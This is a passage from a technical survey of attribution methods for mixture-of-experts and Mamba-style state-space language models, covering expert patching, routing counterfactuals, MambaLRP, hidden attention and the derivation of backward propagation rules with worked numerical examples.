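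To restore an expert, they subtracted its weighted output $g_i E_i(x)$ in the noised run from its weighted output in the clean run, then added the difference to the layer's output in the noised run. If the router skipped the expert in either run, its output for that run counts as zero. This is the reverse of zeroing, with no renormalizing and no replacement expert in the patched layer. The noised run then continues from the patched output, so later routers can presumably respond to the change.

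The researchers used 128 facts to choose one layer and one expert per model, then tested those choices on 128 other facts. An expert qualified only if it ran on at least half of the first 128 facts. As a control, they measured the rescue from other experts that the router had selected for the same prompt in the same layer.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue from the whole layer output | 0.90 | 0.46 |
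| Expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue from that expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Advantage over other selected experts | 0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounts for about half of the layer's effect. A patch taken from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.03, so the expert's effect depends on using the right fact. The expert's advantage over the selected expert with the most similar gate weight was 0.46, which fell to 0.19 when both patches had the same length. Patch size therefore explains more than half, but not all, of the advantage. The patch usually raised the probability of the right answer, but never enough to make it the model's top prediction.

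Expert 69 ran on 116 of the 128 test prompts, although the layer selects only eight of its 128 experts per token. Its effect varied with the type of fact, with a mean rescue of 1.39 for facts about where someone worked, 1.07 for facts about countries, and 0.02 for genres. Each average covers only five to seven facts, but the differences suggest that how often the router selects an expert is a poor guide to when that expert matters.

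In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other selected expert. Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect there comes from the selected pair, because restoring the pair beat restoring random pairs from the layer by 0.30. This comparison is weaker than it looks because an expert that ran in neither the clean nor the noised run has a patch of zero, so most random pairs restore at most one expert. When both runs select the same two experts, 15 of the 27 other possible pairs have no effect.

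A second comparison avoids most of this problem by using as alternatives only experts that were active in at least one of the two runs. In the 70 cases where such alternatives exist, the original pair was still ahead by 0.18.

Lu and colleagues did not compute attribution scores, so their study does not show whether a backward method would have found expert 69. Herbst and colleagues computed direct logit attribution scores but did not intervene on the model. Scoring the eight selected experts in layer 44 and checking whether the ranking matches their measured rescue would combine the two approaches and take fairly little compute.

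### From single experts to circuits

Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of components, and the links between them, that reproduces a behaviour. Lu and colleagues say their results do not form a complete circuit from subject to answer. They searched for experts only in the layer they had already chosen and patched only the last position.

Their data do show one obstacle to finding such a circuit with attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect using a gradient from only one of the two runs. In the 70 Mixtral cases above, the noise changed which experts layer 19 selected. The estimate would then have to extend across a jump that the gradient does not capture, and the same could happen in any other layer.

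Researchers who describe a circuit in a mixture-of-experts model therefore have to state which routes they assume. If they remove everything outside the circuit and rerun the routers, the remaining components may run with experts that are not part of the circuit. If they freeze the routers, the test doesn't show whether the circuit can produce those routes. For instance, freezing would hide that expert 9 in OLMoE's first layer controls whether an expert in layer 4 becomes active.

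### Routes the model did not take

Fixed-routing attribution gives every unselected expert a score of zero. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when some of those experts run, using the models' own correct solutions to hard problems from the MATH dataset.

At one token and one layer, they added random noise to the router scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and selected the top experts again. They repeated this to get 32 alternative sets of the normal size. For each set, they recomputed the gate weights and ran the rest of the model, letting later routers respond to the change. They then measured the probability of the next token in the correct solution.

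The study therefore tests whole sets of experts, not single experts or neurons. The table shows the results for the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no routers after it, and groups tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes.

| Average under alternatives | Share of tokens | Probability, normal route | Probability, best route | Normal route is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
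| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50 to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| Up to 50% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

On about 7% of tokens, a different set of experts could raise the next token's probability by 20 percentage points. The possible gain on such tokens was 12, 21 and 25 points in the final layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, respectively. It was smaller in earlier layers of Qwen3, at 11 points in the first layer and 13 in the middle one.

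As the top row shows, the average alternative choice of experts also gives the right token a probability above 90% on most tokens. Fixed-routing scores credit the selected experts with everything they add to the logit, even though other experts would usually have done nearly as well.

Yoon and colleagues interpret the bottom row as a failure of the router, which they call uninformative on these tokens. The 20-point gap overstates the failure because it compares one route with the best of 33, chosen with knowledge of the next token. The normal route also ranked better than the last column suggests. A route picked at random from the 33 would be the best 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. On the hardest tokens, the normal route was the best less than 3% of the time, but it was in the top ten 37% of the time.

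One possible reason is that the normal route is at the centre of the sampled ones, so the noisier routes produce both the best and the worst results. The next token in the solution may also not be the only good one. When the model gives it a probability of 40%, another token might have led to an equally correct solution.

Some evidence suggests that the better routes' advantage is not just due to chance. The researchers retrained only the final router of two models to prefer these routes, leaving all experts unchanged. They report that this changed the share of competition problems the models solved within a given number of attempts.

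The study also derives the training gradient for a router score. This gradient has the same form as the backward rule for gate weights in the previous section and is zero for every unselected expert. Like attribution, training therefore provides no direct signal about how an unselected expert would have performed on that token.

### Moving router scores between prompts

A change in routing can alter the output without carrying the information the researcher cares about. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) distinguished the two in nine mixture-of-experts models. Each model read a solution up to some step and judged whether that step was correct. The study used 290 pairs of solutions. Both solutions in a pair were to the same problem, but one was correct and the other had its first error at the step being judged.

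They recorded the router scores on one solution and inserted them while the model processed another. The router then used the inserted scores to select and weight experts as usual. They measured the model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct" in log-probability per token.

Swapping router scores within a pair, across all layers, moved the judgments toward those of the other solution in all nine models. The effect was larger than that of random changes of the same size. But this could happen even if routing carries no information about errors. Suppose the preference is +1 for the wrong step and −1 for the correct one, and any disturbance of the routing pushes both to zero. Each preference then moves one unit toward the other, whatever scores were inserted.

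Du and colleagues therefore added a second test. They kept the solution being judged the same and inserted scores from either the correct or the wrong solution to a different problem. If routing conveys correctness, scores from the wrong solution should make the model more likely to answer "incorrect" than scores from the correct one. The table gives the number of models in which they found this difference.

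| Inserted activations | Models with a clear difference |
|---|---|
| Router scores, one layer | 0 of 9 |
| Router scores, all layers | 1 of 9 |
| Output of the expert layer, one layer | 5 of 9 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 of 9 |

In eight of the models, a simple classifier could tell correct steps from wrong ones using the router scores alone, but the models' judgments rarely depended on that information.

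This result is fairly encouraging for fixed-routing attribution. Swapping expert outputs transferred the difference in five models, while swapping only the routing in the same layer transferred it in none, so the difference seems to lie more in the experts' outputs than in which experts run. But the test covers a single task, and some of the models were not very good at it. OLMoE judged only 57% of the steps correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

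The study also gives a reason to interpret ablations cautiously, because disturbing the routing can change an answer considerably even when the routing does not carry the relevant information. A large effect alone therefore does not confirm an attribution. Inserting activations from matched examples with different content is a more specific test.

### Input tokens in Mixtral

AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method by Achtibat and colleagues, is the clearest example of an attribution method that propagates scores through a language model's router. Here it scores input tokens. It applies the same derivative rule to the router's softmax as to the softmax in attention, and it divides a product's score equally between the factors. It keeps the selected experts fixed throughout.

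Half of an expert's score therefore goes to its gate weight and half to its output. Inside the expert, the product of gate and content splits the output's half equally, so in the notation of the previous section the weights are one half for the router path and one quarter each for the up and gate paths. With A and B selected, the layer would return 1.43 of its 2.46, and a bias term would absorb the remaining 42%. This is the plain derivative rule with more weight on the router than an equal three-way split would give it.

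Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on SQuAD v2, where the model answers a question about a passage and the dataset marks the answer in the text. They started from CP-LRP, an older method that freezes the attention weights, and extended it to Mixtral by also freezing the SiLU gates and gate weights. They then replaced its rules one layer type at a time.

| Rules | Top-scored token is in the answer | Overlap with the answer |
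|---|---|---|
| All control paths frozen | 50% | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP rules in attention | 70% | 0.53 |
| Also in the experts' SiLU gates | 78% | 0.57 |
| Also in the router | 96% | 0.72 |

Sending scores through the router made a large difference. The complete method found the answer more often than any baseline. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, found it less often (86%), but its attributions overlapped more closely with the marked text (0.83).

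However, the experiment checks only whether the highlighted text looks right to a person, which Achtibat and colleagues call plausibility, and involves no intervention. They note that the model may use more of the passage than the marked answer. In one of their examples, the question is "In what country is Normandy located?", and AttnLRP highlights "France" while CP-LRP highlights "Normandy". The benchmark counts only "France" as correct. But Mixtral's training data probably included many statements that Normandy is in France, so the word "Normandy" may have been enough to produce the answer.

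The researchers did remove input tokens in a test on Llama-2-7B, a dense model, and the new rules for attention and SiLU gates improved the results there too. This makes it more likely that the Mixtral gains are partly real, but the test did not cover the router rule, because a dense model has no router. The missing experiment is to remove Mixtral's top-scored tokens and let the routers choose experts again, first using scores computed with frozen gate weights and then using scores propagated through the router.

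### Input features in small classifiers

In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test of this kind, but on small classifiers that combine images, text or medical records. Some of these models assign each expert a role, such as handling information found in only one type of input. They asked whether such roles make attributions more faithful, and whether training the experts to have less similar internal representations helps.

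The test scored input features with a method based on attention and gradients, replaced the top 5 to 25% with average values, and measured the drop in the model's prediction. The gap in the table is this drop minus the drop from masking random features. The results are for ENRICO, a dataset of app screens.

| Training | Gap over random masking |
|---|---|
| No roles, no separation | 16.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 |
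| Separation only | 17.5 |
| Roles and separation | 29.1 |

Roles alone did not help on this dataset, but combining them with separation did. Separation also widened the gap on the other two datasets. It raised the gap on ENRICO from 20.2 to 29.0 in a standard sparse model without roles, which routes more like a language model.

The attribution method and the test treat routing differently. Kim and colleagues take gradients through each expert's attention, which the routing weights do not depend on, so the scores leave out a feature's effect on those weights. When the test masks a feature, the model computes new routing weights. A feature that matters mainly through the router would therefore score low but cause a large drop when masked.

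The gains also come from retraining the model, with the attribution method unchanged. A model that relies on fewer features is easier to explain with any reasonable ranking, so a wider gap does not mean the method follows routing better. The improvement on ENRICO is also uncertain, because the result for roles and separation had a standard deviation of 11.4 across three training runs. The researchers also chose the separation strength from 18 values by maximizing the same kind of gap on validation data, while the baseline had no such setting to tune.

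## Propagating through the recurrence of a state-space layer

Freezing $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ simplifies a selective state-space layer much as freezing simplifies a mixture-of-experts layer. The layer becomes linear in its inputs, so a method can carry the effective target back through it exactly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues base MambaLRP on this step, which in effect treats the selective layer as a standard state-space layer.

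For one channel, the frozen weight from token $s$ to the output at position $t$ is

$$W_{ts} = C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\,B_s$$

For $s = t$ there are no transitions in between, so the weight is $C_t B_t$, plus the skip weight $D$.

In Mamba, the transitions always shrink the state. The layer computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the input, and the transition is $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ with a fixed negative $A$. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the decay from $s$ to $t$ depends only on the sum of the step sizes after $s$.

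### The reverse scan

Write $\tau_s$ for the effective target at the layer's output $y_s$, and $\eta_s$ for the effective target at the state $h_s$. The state at position $s$ affects the result in two ways: the layer reads it out at $s$, and the layer carries it into the next state. The backward rule has one term for each:

$$\eta_s = A_{s+1}^{\top}\,\eta_{s+1} + C_s^{\top}\tau_s$$

The scan starts at the last position, where only the second term exists, and works back to the first token. The target for the input at $s$ is then $B_s^{\top}\eta_s + D\,\tau_s$, and multiplying it by $x_s$ gives the input's score.

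Suppose three tokens have inputs 2, 1 and 3. $B$ is 1 everywhere, the transitions into positions 2 and 3 are 0.5 and 0.8, and the readout at position 3 is 1.5. There is no skip term, and only the last output matters, with a target of 1. The state at position 3 is 4.6, so the output is $1.5 \times 4.6 = 6.9$.

| Position | Input | State | Target at the state | Score of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
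| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 × 2 + 3 = 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The scores sum to 6.9. The explicit weights give the same split, since token 1 has a weight of $1.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, but the scan does not have to build them. The scan also conserves the score at each step. The state at position 2 has a score of $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$, the combined contribution of tokens 1 and 2. However, if token 2's own input set the transition to 0.5, the split does not credit token 2 for halving token 1's contribution.

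The layers above often read several output positions, and one scan handles any number of them. Suppose they also read position 2, where the readout and the target are both 1. The target at state 2 rises from 1.2 to 2.2, and the target at state 1 rises from 0.6 to 1.1. The scores become 2.2, 2.2 and 4.5, which sum to 8.9, the combined value of the two outputs.

A Mamba block also applies a short convolution and a SiLU before the recurrence, and a SiLU gate after it. The convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it. The gate takes the same product split as the gate in a SwiGLU neuron.

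The convolution is linear, but the SiLU after it makes the split between tokens less obvious. Suppose two neighbouring tokens contribute 3 and −1 to one entry. The SiLU of their sum is 1.76. Applying SiLU to each part separately gives 2.86 and −0.27, which sum to 2.59. The ratio rule instead multiplies both parts by the frozen sigmoid of the sum, 0.88, and gets 2.64 and −0.88, which sum to 1.76.

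Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked conservation through whole models by comparing the output score with the sum of the input scores. They tested Mamba-130M on movie reviews and the image model Vim-S on ImageNet. With gradient times input, the sum was far from the output score, while with MambaLRP it was close. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to bias terms, which don't belong to any input.

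### The same weights as an attention matrix

The weights $W_{ts}$ for all pairs of positions form a lower-triangular matrix, like the one in causal attention. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, call it hidden attention because the model never computes the matrix explicitly. In their reading, $C_t$ acts as a query, $B_s$ scaled by the step size acts as a key, and the product of transitions controls how much history is retained between positions $s$ and $t$.

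The matrix differs from softmax attention in several ways:

| | Softmax attention | Hidden attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weights | never negative | either |
| Sum over earlier tokens | 1 | any value |
| Number of matrices | one per head | one per channel |
| Influence of the tokens in between | only through the shared denominator | each one multiplies the weight |

In the three-token example, the last row of the matrix is 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5, and these weights sum to 3.3. If the readout were −1.5, all three would be negative.

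Hidden attention produces too many matrices to inspect by eye. A layer of the small image model Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 384 channels, each with its own matrix, while a layer of the comparable Transformer, DeiT-Tiny, has three heads. Most uses of hidden attention therefore average the matrices.

The property in the last row of the table lets the recurrence do something that a single attention head cannot. In the conference version of the paper, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) prove that one simplified channel can count consecutive ones in a binary sequence, restarting at every zero, by using the current input as its transition. A single attention head with one-dimensional inputs and no position encoding cannot do this, even for three tokens. The channel is also an extreme case for attribution with frozen parameters, because a zero that erases a long count gets an attribution score of zero.

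### Cost in sequence length

For a prompt of $L$ tokens, one channel's matrix has about $L^2/2$ nonzero weights, so doubling the prompt length roughly quadruples the number of weights. The reverse scan takes one step per token.

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) describes a 370-million-parameter Mamba model with 48 layers and a width of 1,024, which each block doubles to 2,048 channels. For a 4,000-token prompt, the model's hidden attention matrices would contain about 790 billion weights. The scan produces one target per token and channel in each layer, or about 390 million numbers in total. It can discard each layer's targets once it has computed those for the layer below.

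Ali and colleagues list the quadratic complexity as a limitation. They also show how to avoid it for a single row, such as the last token's, by reusing each partial product of transitions to compute the next entry. Within one layer, that row is enough to explain the last token. In lower layers, the effective target is nonzero at many positions, so the matrix form needs the rows for all of them. The reverse scan takes the same amount of computation in both cases.

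How long an explanation takes can depend more on the implementation than on the propagation rule. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, timed MambaLRP on a video model. The released code took 15 to 20 seconds per explanation (the paper's text and table give different figures). When they rewrote the same rule with an optimized routine for the recurrence, it took 0.14 seconds.

### Perturbation tests of hidden attention

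Ali and colleagues turned the matrices into input scores in three ways. Raw attention averages the matrices, and rollout multiplies the averaged matrices of successive layers. Only the third method, Mamba-Attribution, depends on the class the model predicts, because it multiplies the averaged weights by averaged gradients.

On ImageNet, they blacked out image patches in order of their scores and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Removing the highest-scored patches first should give a low value, and removing the lowest-scored first should give a high one. The follow-up, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024), extended the matrix to cover the rest of the block by multiplying the frozen output gate, the recurrence, the frozen sigmoid of the SiLU and the convolution into one matrix.

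| Score | Highest first, recurrence only | Highest first, whole block | Lowest first, recurrence only | Lowest first, whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

The extended matrix is better in every comparison, so a rule for the recurrence alone misses much of how a Mamba block moves information. Zimerman and colleagues also measured how well the scores outline the object in an image. Leaving out the convolution lowered the overlap from 62.5 to 50.6, and leaving out the gate lowered it to 55.8. Leaving out the SiLU made almost no difference.

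The gains on language were smaller. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the researchers started from a prompt of placeholders and restored the highest-scored tokens first. The score for Mamba-1.3B rose from 0.915 to 0.934. When they removed the lowest-scored tokens first, the error in the model's output fell from 1.77 to 1.59. The results for the 2.8B model were similar.

The ImageNet and ARC-Easy tables do not include a random ranking. In the original paper, Ali and colleagues instead compare their scores with those of Transformers, but they warn against reading this as a comparison of methods. Blacking out patches may harm a Mamba model more than a Transformer.

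The reverse scan should also give better scores, because a weight measures how strongly the layer would transmit an input, not what the input contained. In the three-token example, token 1 has half the weight of token 2, but they contribute equally because token 1's input is twice as large.

Averaging over channels loses more information. Suppose one channel has a weight of 1 and a gradient of 1, and another has a weight of −1 and a gradient of −1. Both channels increase the output. Mamba-Attribution averages the weights and the gradients separately, so both averages are zero and so is the score. The reverse scan multiplies the weight by the target within each channel before summing over channels.

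After averaging, the sign of a value no longer shows reliably whether a token helped or hurt. This may be why Mamba-Attribution works better without its negative values, which it sets to zero. When Ali and colleagues kept them for Mamba-1.3B, the ARC-Easy score fell from 0.915 to 0.756.

### What later comparisons found

Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, computes the vector that token $s$ adds to a layer's output at position $t$, with the parameters and the gate frozen. This vector reflects the token's content as well as its weight. In its simplest form, LaTIM scores the token by the vector's length.

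They tested it on small models trained to copy a string, where the right source token is known, and on translation models, where reference alignments show which words correspond. The table gives average precision for copying and alignment error for German-to-English translation with 130-million-parameter models.

| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 (higher is better) | Copying, Mamba-2 | Alignment error, Mamba-1 (lower is better) | Alignment error, Mamba-2 |
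|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.50 | – |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Hidden attention does worse than LaTIM in all four columns, and by a wide margin in three. The alignment comparison favors LaTIM and hidden attention because their scores come from their best layer, while MambaLRP combines all layers. When Pitorro and Treviso combined LaTIM's scores across layers, its alignment error on Mamba-1 rose to 0.68, worse than MambaLRP's.

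These tests compare scores with an expected pattern without intervening on the model. The copying test is the more convincing of the two because a model cannot copy a token without getting information from it, though it may get that information in a different layer from the one being scored.

LaTIM's split is approximate because it applies SiLU separately to each token's part of the convolution. Pitorro and Treviso tried several approximations, including Taylor expansions, and found this one the most accurate. They also retrained a model without the SiLU, which made the split exact and left translation quality and alignment error almost unchanged. Freezing the SiLU's sigmoid would make the parts sum to the whole without retraining.

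READ, the video method, is closer to direct logit attribution. Trędowicz and colleagues split the final state of each layer exactly among the video patches and project each share onto the predicted class, ignoring how later layers transform it. READ therefore needs no backward pass and can discard each layer's data immediately. A version that does so used 0.06 GB of extra memory, compared with 7 GB for the fast version of MambaLRP.

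If a token only lengthens the residual stream, the final normalization keeps the logit unchanged, but a method that freezes the normalization factor still gives the token credit. Unlike most methods, READ removes this credit by using an averaged gradient. The removed part made up 32 to 44% of the readout direction.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared MambaLRP and READ by how quickly inserting the top-scored parts restored the prediction and how quickly removing them lowered it. MambaLRP ranked image regions better on all three datasets, for example 0.56 to 0.47 on COIN, a set of instructional videos. READ ranked whole frames better on two of the three. Following effects through later layers therefore seems to help locate regions, but the comparison does not isolate this difference because READ also includes several corrections that MambaLRP lacks.

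One of those corrections deals with decay. In these models' backward scan, the first frame comes just before the position that the classifier reads, so its content decays least. MambaLRP scored the first frame highest in 67% of clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, and READ did so in 28%, compared with the 6% expected by chance. READ partly divides out how much any content at a position could reach the classifier, which lowers the first frame's score by design. The percentages alone don't show which method is right, since a model may rely more on the content that has decayed least.

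*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) reports higher faithfulness than MambaLRP on two sizes of the image model VMamba. The method compares the input with a reference input and uses special rules for interactions between the recurrence's factors. The result suggests that freezing the parameters reduces faithfulness, but the reference input may also account for some of the gain.

### Transitions in Mamba-2

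In Mamba, each entry of a channel's state decays at its own rate. Mamba-2 uses one number $a_t$ for all the entries, so the weight separates into a decay and a dot product:

$$W_{ts} = \left(a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1}\right)\,C_t\cdot B_s$$

The backward step multiplies the target by $a_{s+1}$. All channels in a head share these weights, so each head has one matrix, as in attention.

The weights are also easier to interpret in Mamba-2. In the original Mamba, the sign of a weight can change with distance because state entries can decay at different rates. Suppose two entries contribute 2 and −1 before decay, for a total of 1. If the first decays to 10% and the second to 90%, the total becomes −0.7. In Mamba-2, both entries decay equally, so the sign depends only on the two tokens' $C_t$ and $B_s$.

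Mamba-2 adds a normalization after the output gate. Zimerman et al. and Pitorro and Treviso both treat its scaling factor as a constant, as other methods do for the normalization before a layer.

### Transitions in delta-rule layers

Delta-rule layers such as DeltaNet use the state as a table of keys and values. Before writing a new value under a key, the layer removes some of what the state already holds under that key. For one value channel, with a key $k_t$ of length one, a value $v_t$, a query $q_t$ and a write strength $\beta_t$,

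$$h_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)h_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t\cdot h_t$$

The transition is now a full matrix that depends on the current key. It mixes the state's entries, so a method can no longer treat each entry separately, and the order of the transitions matters. With keys, queries and write strengths frozen, the layer is still linear in its values, and the reverse scan still works:

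$$\eta_s = \eta_{s+1} - \beta_{s+1}\,k_{s+1}\left(k_{s+1}\cdot\eta_{s+1}\right) + q_s\,\tau_s$$

Each step needs only a dot product and a subtraction for the transition, so the cost remains linear in the length of the prompt.

For example, let token 1 write the value 2 under the key (1, 0), and let token 2 write the value 1, both with full strength. The layer then reads the state with the query (1, 0). The amount of token 1's value that survives depends on token 2's key:

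| Key of token 2 | Output | Frozen split: token 1, token 2 | Alternative split: token 1, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.88 | 1.28, 0.6 | 2, −0.12 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 1 | 2, −1 |

The frozen split subtracts the erased amount from token 1's score. The alternative treats token 2's write as a correction, the difference between its value and the stored value, so it subtracts the erased amount from token 2's score. In both splits, the scores sum to the output. When the keys are identical, one split gives token 2 a score of +1 and the other gives it −1.

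Removing token 2 would raise the output from 1 to 2 in that case, which agrees with the alternative. Removing token 1 would change nothing, which agrees with the frozen split. Pitorro and Treviso say that LaTIM can be adapted to DeltaNet, but they tested it only on the two versions of Mamba.

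## Propagating through input-dependent state-space parameters

In a selective state-space layer, the input also determines what the layer writes to its state, what it keeps and what it reads out. The reverse scan holds these choices fixed, so it assigns a token no credit for, say, making the layer read out something stored long before.

Mamba computes these parameters from the token's vector $x_t$, after a short convolution and a SiLU:

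$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(w_\Delta\cdot x_t + b), \qquad A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t = \Delta_t\,W_B x_t, \qquad C_t = (W_C x_t)^{\top}$$

Softplus is the function $\ln(1+e^s)$, which is always positive. Each channel has its own step size $\Delta_t$, while all channels share $W_B$ and $W_C$. When the step size is large, the layer writes the current token strongly into its state and discards much of the past. When it is near zero, the layer skips the token.

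### Counting the output three times

With the step sizes frozen, each term of the output, $C_t\,(A_t\cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s\,x_s$, has three factors that are linear in the input, namely $C_t$, $B_s$ and $x_s$. If every input grows by 1%, each of these factors grows by 1% and the output grows by about 3%. Gradient times input therefore sums to three times the output.

The table applies this to the three-token example from the previous section, where the output was 6.9. It lists the total score for each token, because $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on all of a token's channels.

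| Path | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, everything else frozen | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Through $B$ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Through $C$ | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Gradient times input | 2.4 | 2.4 | 15.9 | 20.7 |
| Equal product split | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

The error also changes the tokens' shares of the score. Token 3 gets 65% with everything frozen and 77% with gradient times input, because only the last token determines how the layer reads the state at that position. The output gate adds a fourth factor, which would bring the total to 27.6.

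In their analysis of Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues express this excess as a residual term but do not quantify it. The factor of three follows from the equations above.

### The rules in order

Most operations in the Mamba block need only the dense rules, although Jantsch and colleagues expected that someone would have to derive new backward rules by hand. The table lists the operations in order, with what Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested in their MambaLRP method.

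| Operation | Rule | Tested in MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before the block | freeze the factor | yes |
| Convolution | linear | yes |
| SiLU after the convolution | ratio rule | yes |
| Softplus for the step size | freeze, or use the derivative | only frozen |
| Exponential for the transition | freeze, or use the derivative | only frozen |
| $B_t$ and $C_t$ | freeze, or split the product | only frozen |
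| Recurrence and skip term | linear once the parameters are frozen | yes |
| Output gate | ratio rule, then product split | yes |
| Normalization after the gate (Mamba-2) | freeze the factor | no |

The output gate takes the same rules as the gate of a SwiGLU neuron, with the recurrence's output as the content.

For $B$ and $C$, let $\eta_{t,d}$ be the effective target at the state of channel $d$, which the reverse scan supplies, and $\tau_{t,d}$ the target at that channel's output. The two control paths are

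$$g_{B,t} = W_B^{\top}\sum_d \Delta_{t,d}\,x_{t,d}\,\eta_{t,d}, \qquad g_{C,t} = W_C^{\top}\sum_d \tau_{t,d}\,h_{t,d}$$

The first path returns the score of what the layer writes at position $t$, and the second returns the score of what it reads there. Summed over all positions, each path returns the layer's whole score except for the skip term. Weighting the content, $B$ and $C$ paths by three weights that sum to one therefore conserves this score. The skip term keeps its full score because it has only one input-dependent factor.

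A method should apply these weights where the target leaves the scan, because applying them inside the scan would shrink the target again at every position.

These two formulas extend the dense product split. Neither Jantsch and colleagues nor Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested them. As with a dense neuron, conservation does not determine the weights. If token 3's vector were zero and the step sizes stayed fixed, the layer would receive no input at that position and the output would fall by the full 6.9. The frozen rule gives token 3 a score of 4.5, and the equal split gives it 5.3. For tokens 1 and 2, the frozen score of 1.2 exactly matches the corresponding drop, while the equal split is too low.

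### The step size

The step size passes through softplus and then through an exponential. Neither function is zero at zero, so the ratio rule fails for both.

Suppose $A = -1$ in the example. Token 2's transition of 0.5 then requires a step size of 0.69, which is the softplus of zero. No multiple of zero equals 0.69, so the rule cannot conserve the score. For inputs of 0.01 and −0.01, the ratios of step size to input are about 70 and −69.

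Farther from zero, the ratio rule returns the right total, but the ratio can have the wrong sign. Token 3's transition of 0.8 requires a step size of 0.22, which is the softplus of −1.39. The ratio there is −0.16, although increasing softplus's input increases the step size. The sign is wrong for every step size below 0.69.

At a step size of zero, the exponential gives a transition of 1, which preserves all of the past. For token 2, the ratio of transition to step size is 0.5/0.69, or +0.72. Because this ratio is positive, under the rule a larger step size would count as preserving the past, when it actually erases more of the past.

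The derivative has the right sign. For one channel, with $s_t$ the input to softplus and $\sigma$ its slope, the logistic sigmoid,

$$\delta_t = \frac{\partial S}{\partial \Delta_t} = \eta_t\cdot\left(A\,A_t\,h_{t-1} + \frac{B_t x_t}{\Delta_t}\right), \qquad g_{\Delta,t} = \sigma(s_t)\,\delta_t\,w_\Delta$$

The first term is the effect of forgetting and the second is the effect of writing. Since $h_{t-1}$ contains everything the layer has stored so far, one step size acts on every earlier token's contribution. At token 3, the forgetting term is −2.4, because tokens 1 and 2 together contribute 2.4 to the output. At token 2, the two terms are −1.2 and 1.73, so a slightly larger step size would raise the output.

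This rule was also derived but not tested, and it can be inaccurate. Suppose token 2's input contributes 2 to $s_2$ and the bias contributes −2. The derivative gives the input a score of 0.53 for its effect on the step size. Removing that contribution would lower the output by only 0.07, because the gain from forgetting less nearly cancels the loss from writing less.

A product split over the transitions would be worse. A token 1,000 positions back reaches the output through 1,000 transitions, $B$, $C$ and its own content. An equal split over these 1,003 factors would give the content 0.1% of the score. Halving the score at each transition would reduce it to 0.1% after only ten tokens.

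Gradient times step size has the opposite problem. Its forgetting terms for an earlier token add up to that token's contribution times the natural logarithm of the fraction that survives decay. If only 1% survives, the terms sum to −4.6 times the contribution. This is a practical reason to freeze the transitions, even though they depend on the input.

### How MambaLRP restores conservation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started from gradient times input and checked each operation for conservation. They found three places where it fails:

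- *SiLU.* The slope of the sigmoid adds an extra term. MambaLRP freezes the sigmoid.
- *The recurrence.* The scores of $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ should sum to the scores of what they feed into, but the gradient also runs through the parameters. MambaLRP freezes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$.
- *The output gate.* Once the first two are fixed, the gated product is quadratic in the input, so its score doubles. MambaLRP sends half to each factor.

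The implementation is short because ordinary automatic differentiation handles the backward pass. In PyTorch, calling `detach()` on a quantity keeps its value but blocks its gradient. The code detaches the sigmoid in each SiLU, the state-space parameters, the normalization factor and, following the half-rule, half of the gated product. Gradient times input on this modified model gives the MambaLRP scores.

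With optimized routines for the recurrence, an explanation on Mamba-130M took 0.031 seconds, compared with 0.034 seconds for plain gradient times input and 0.97 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

### MambaLRP's tests

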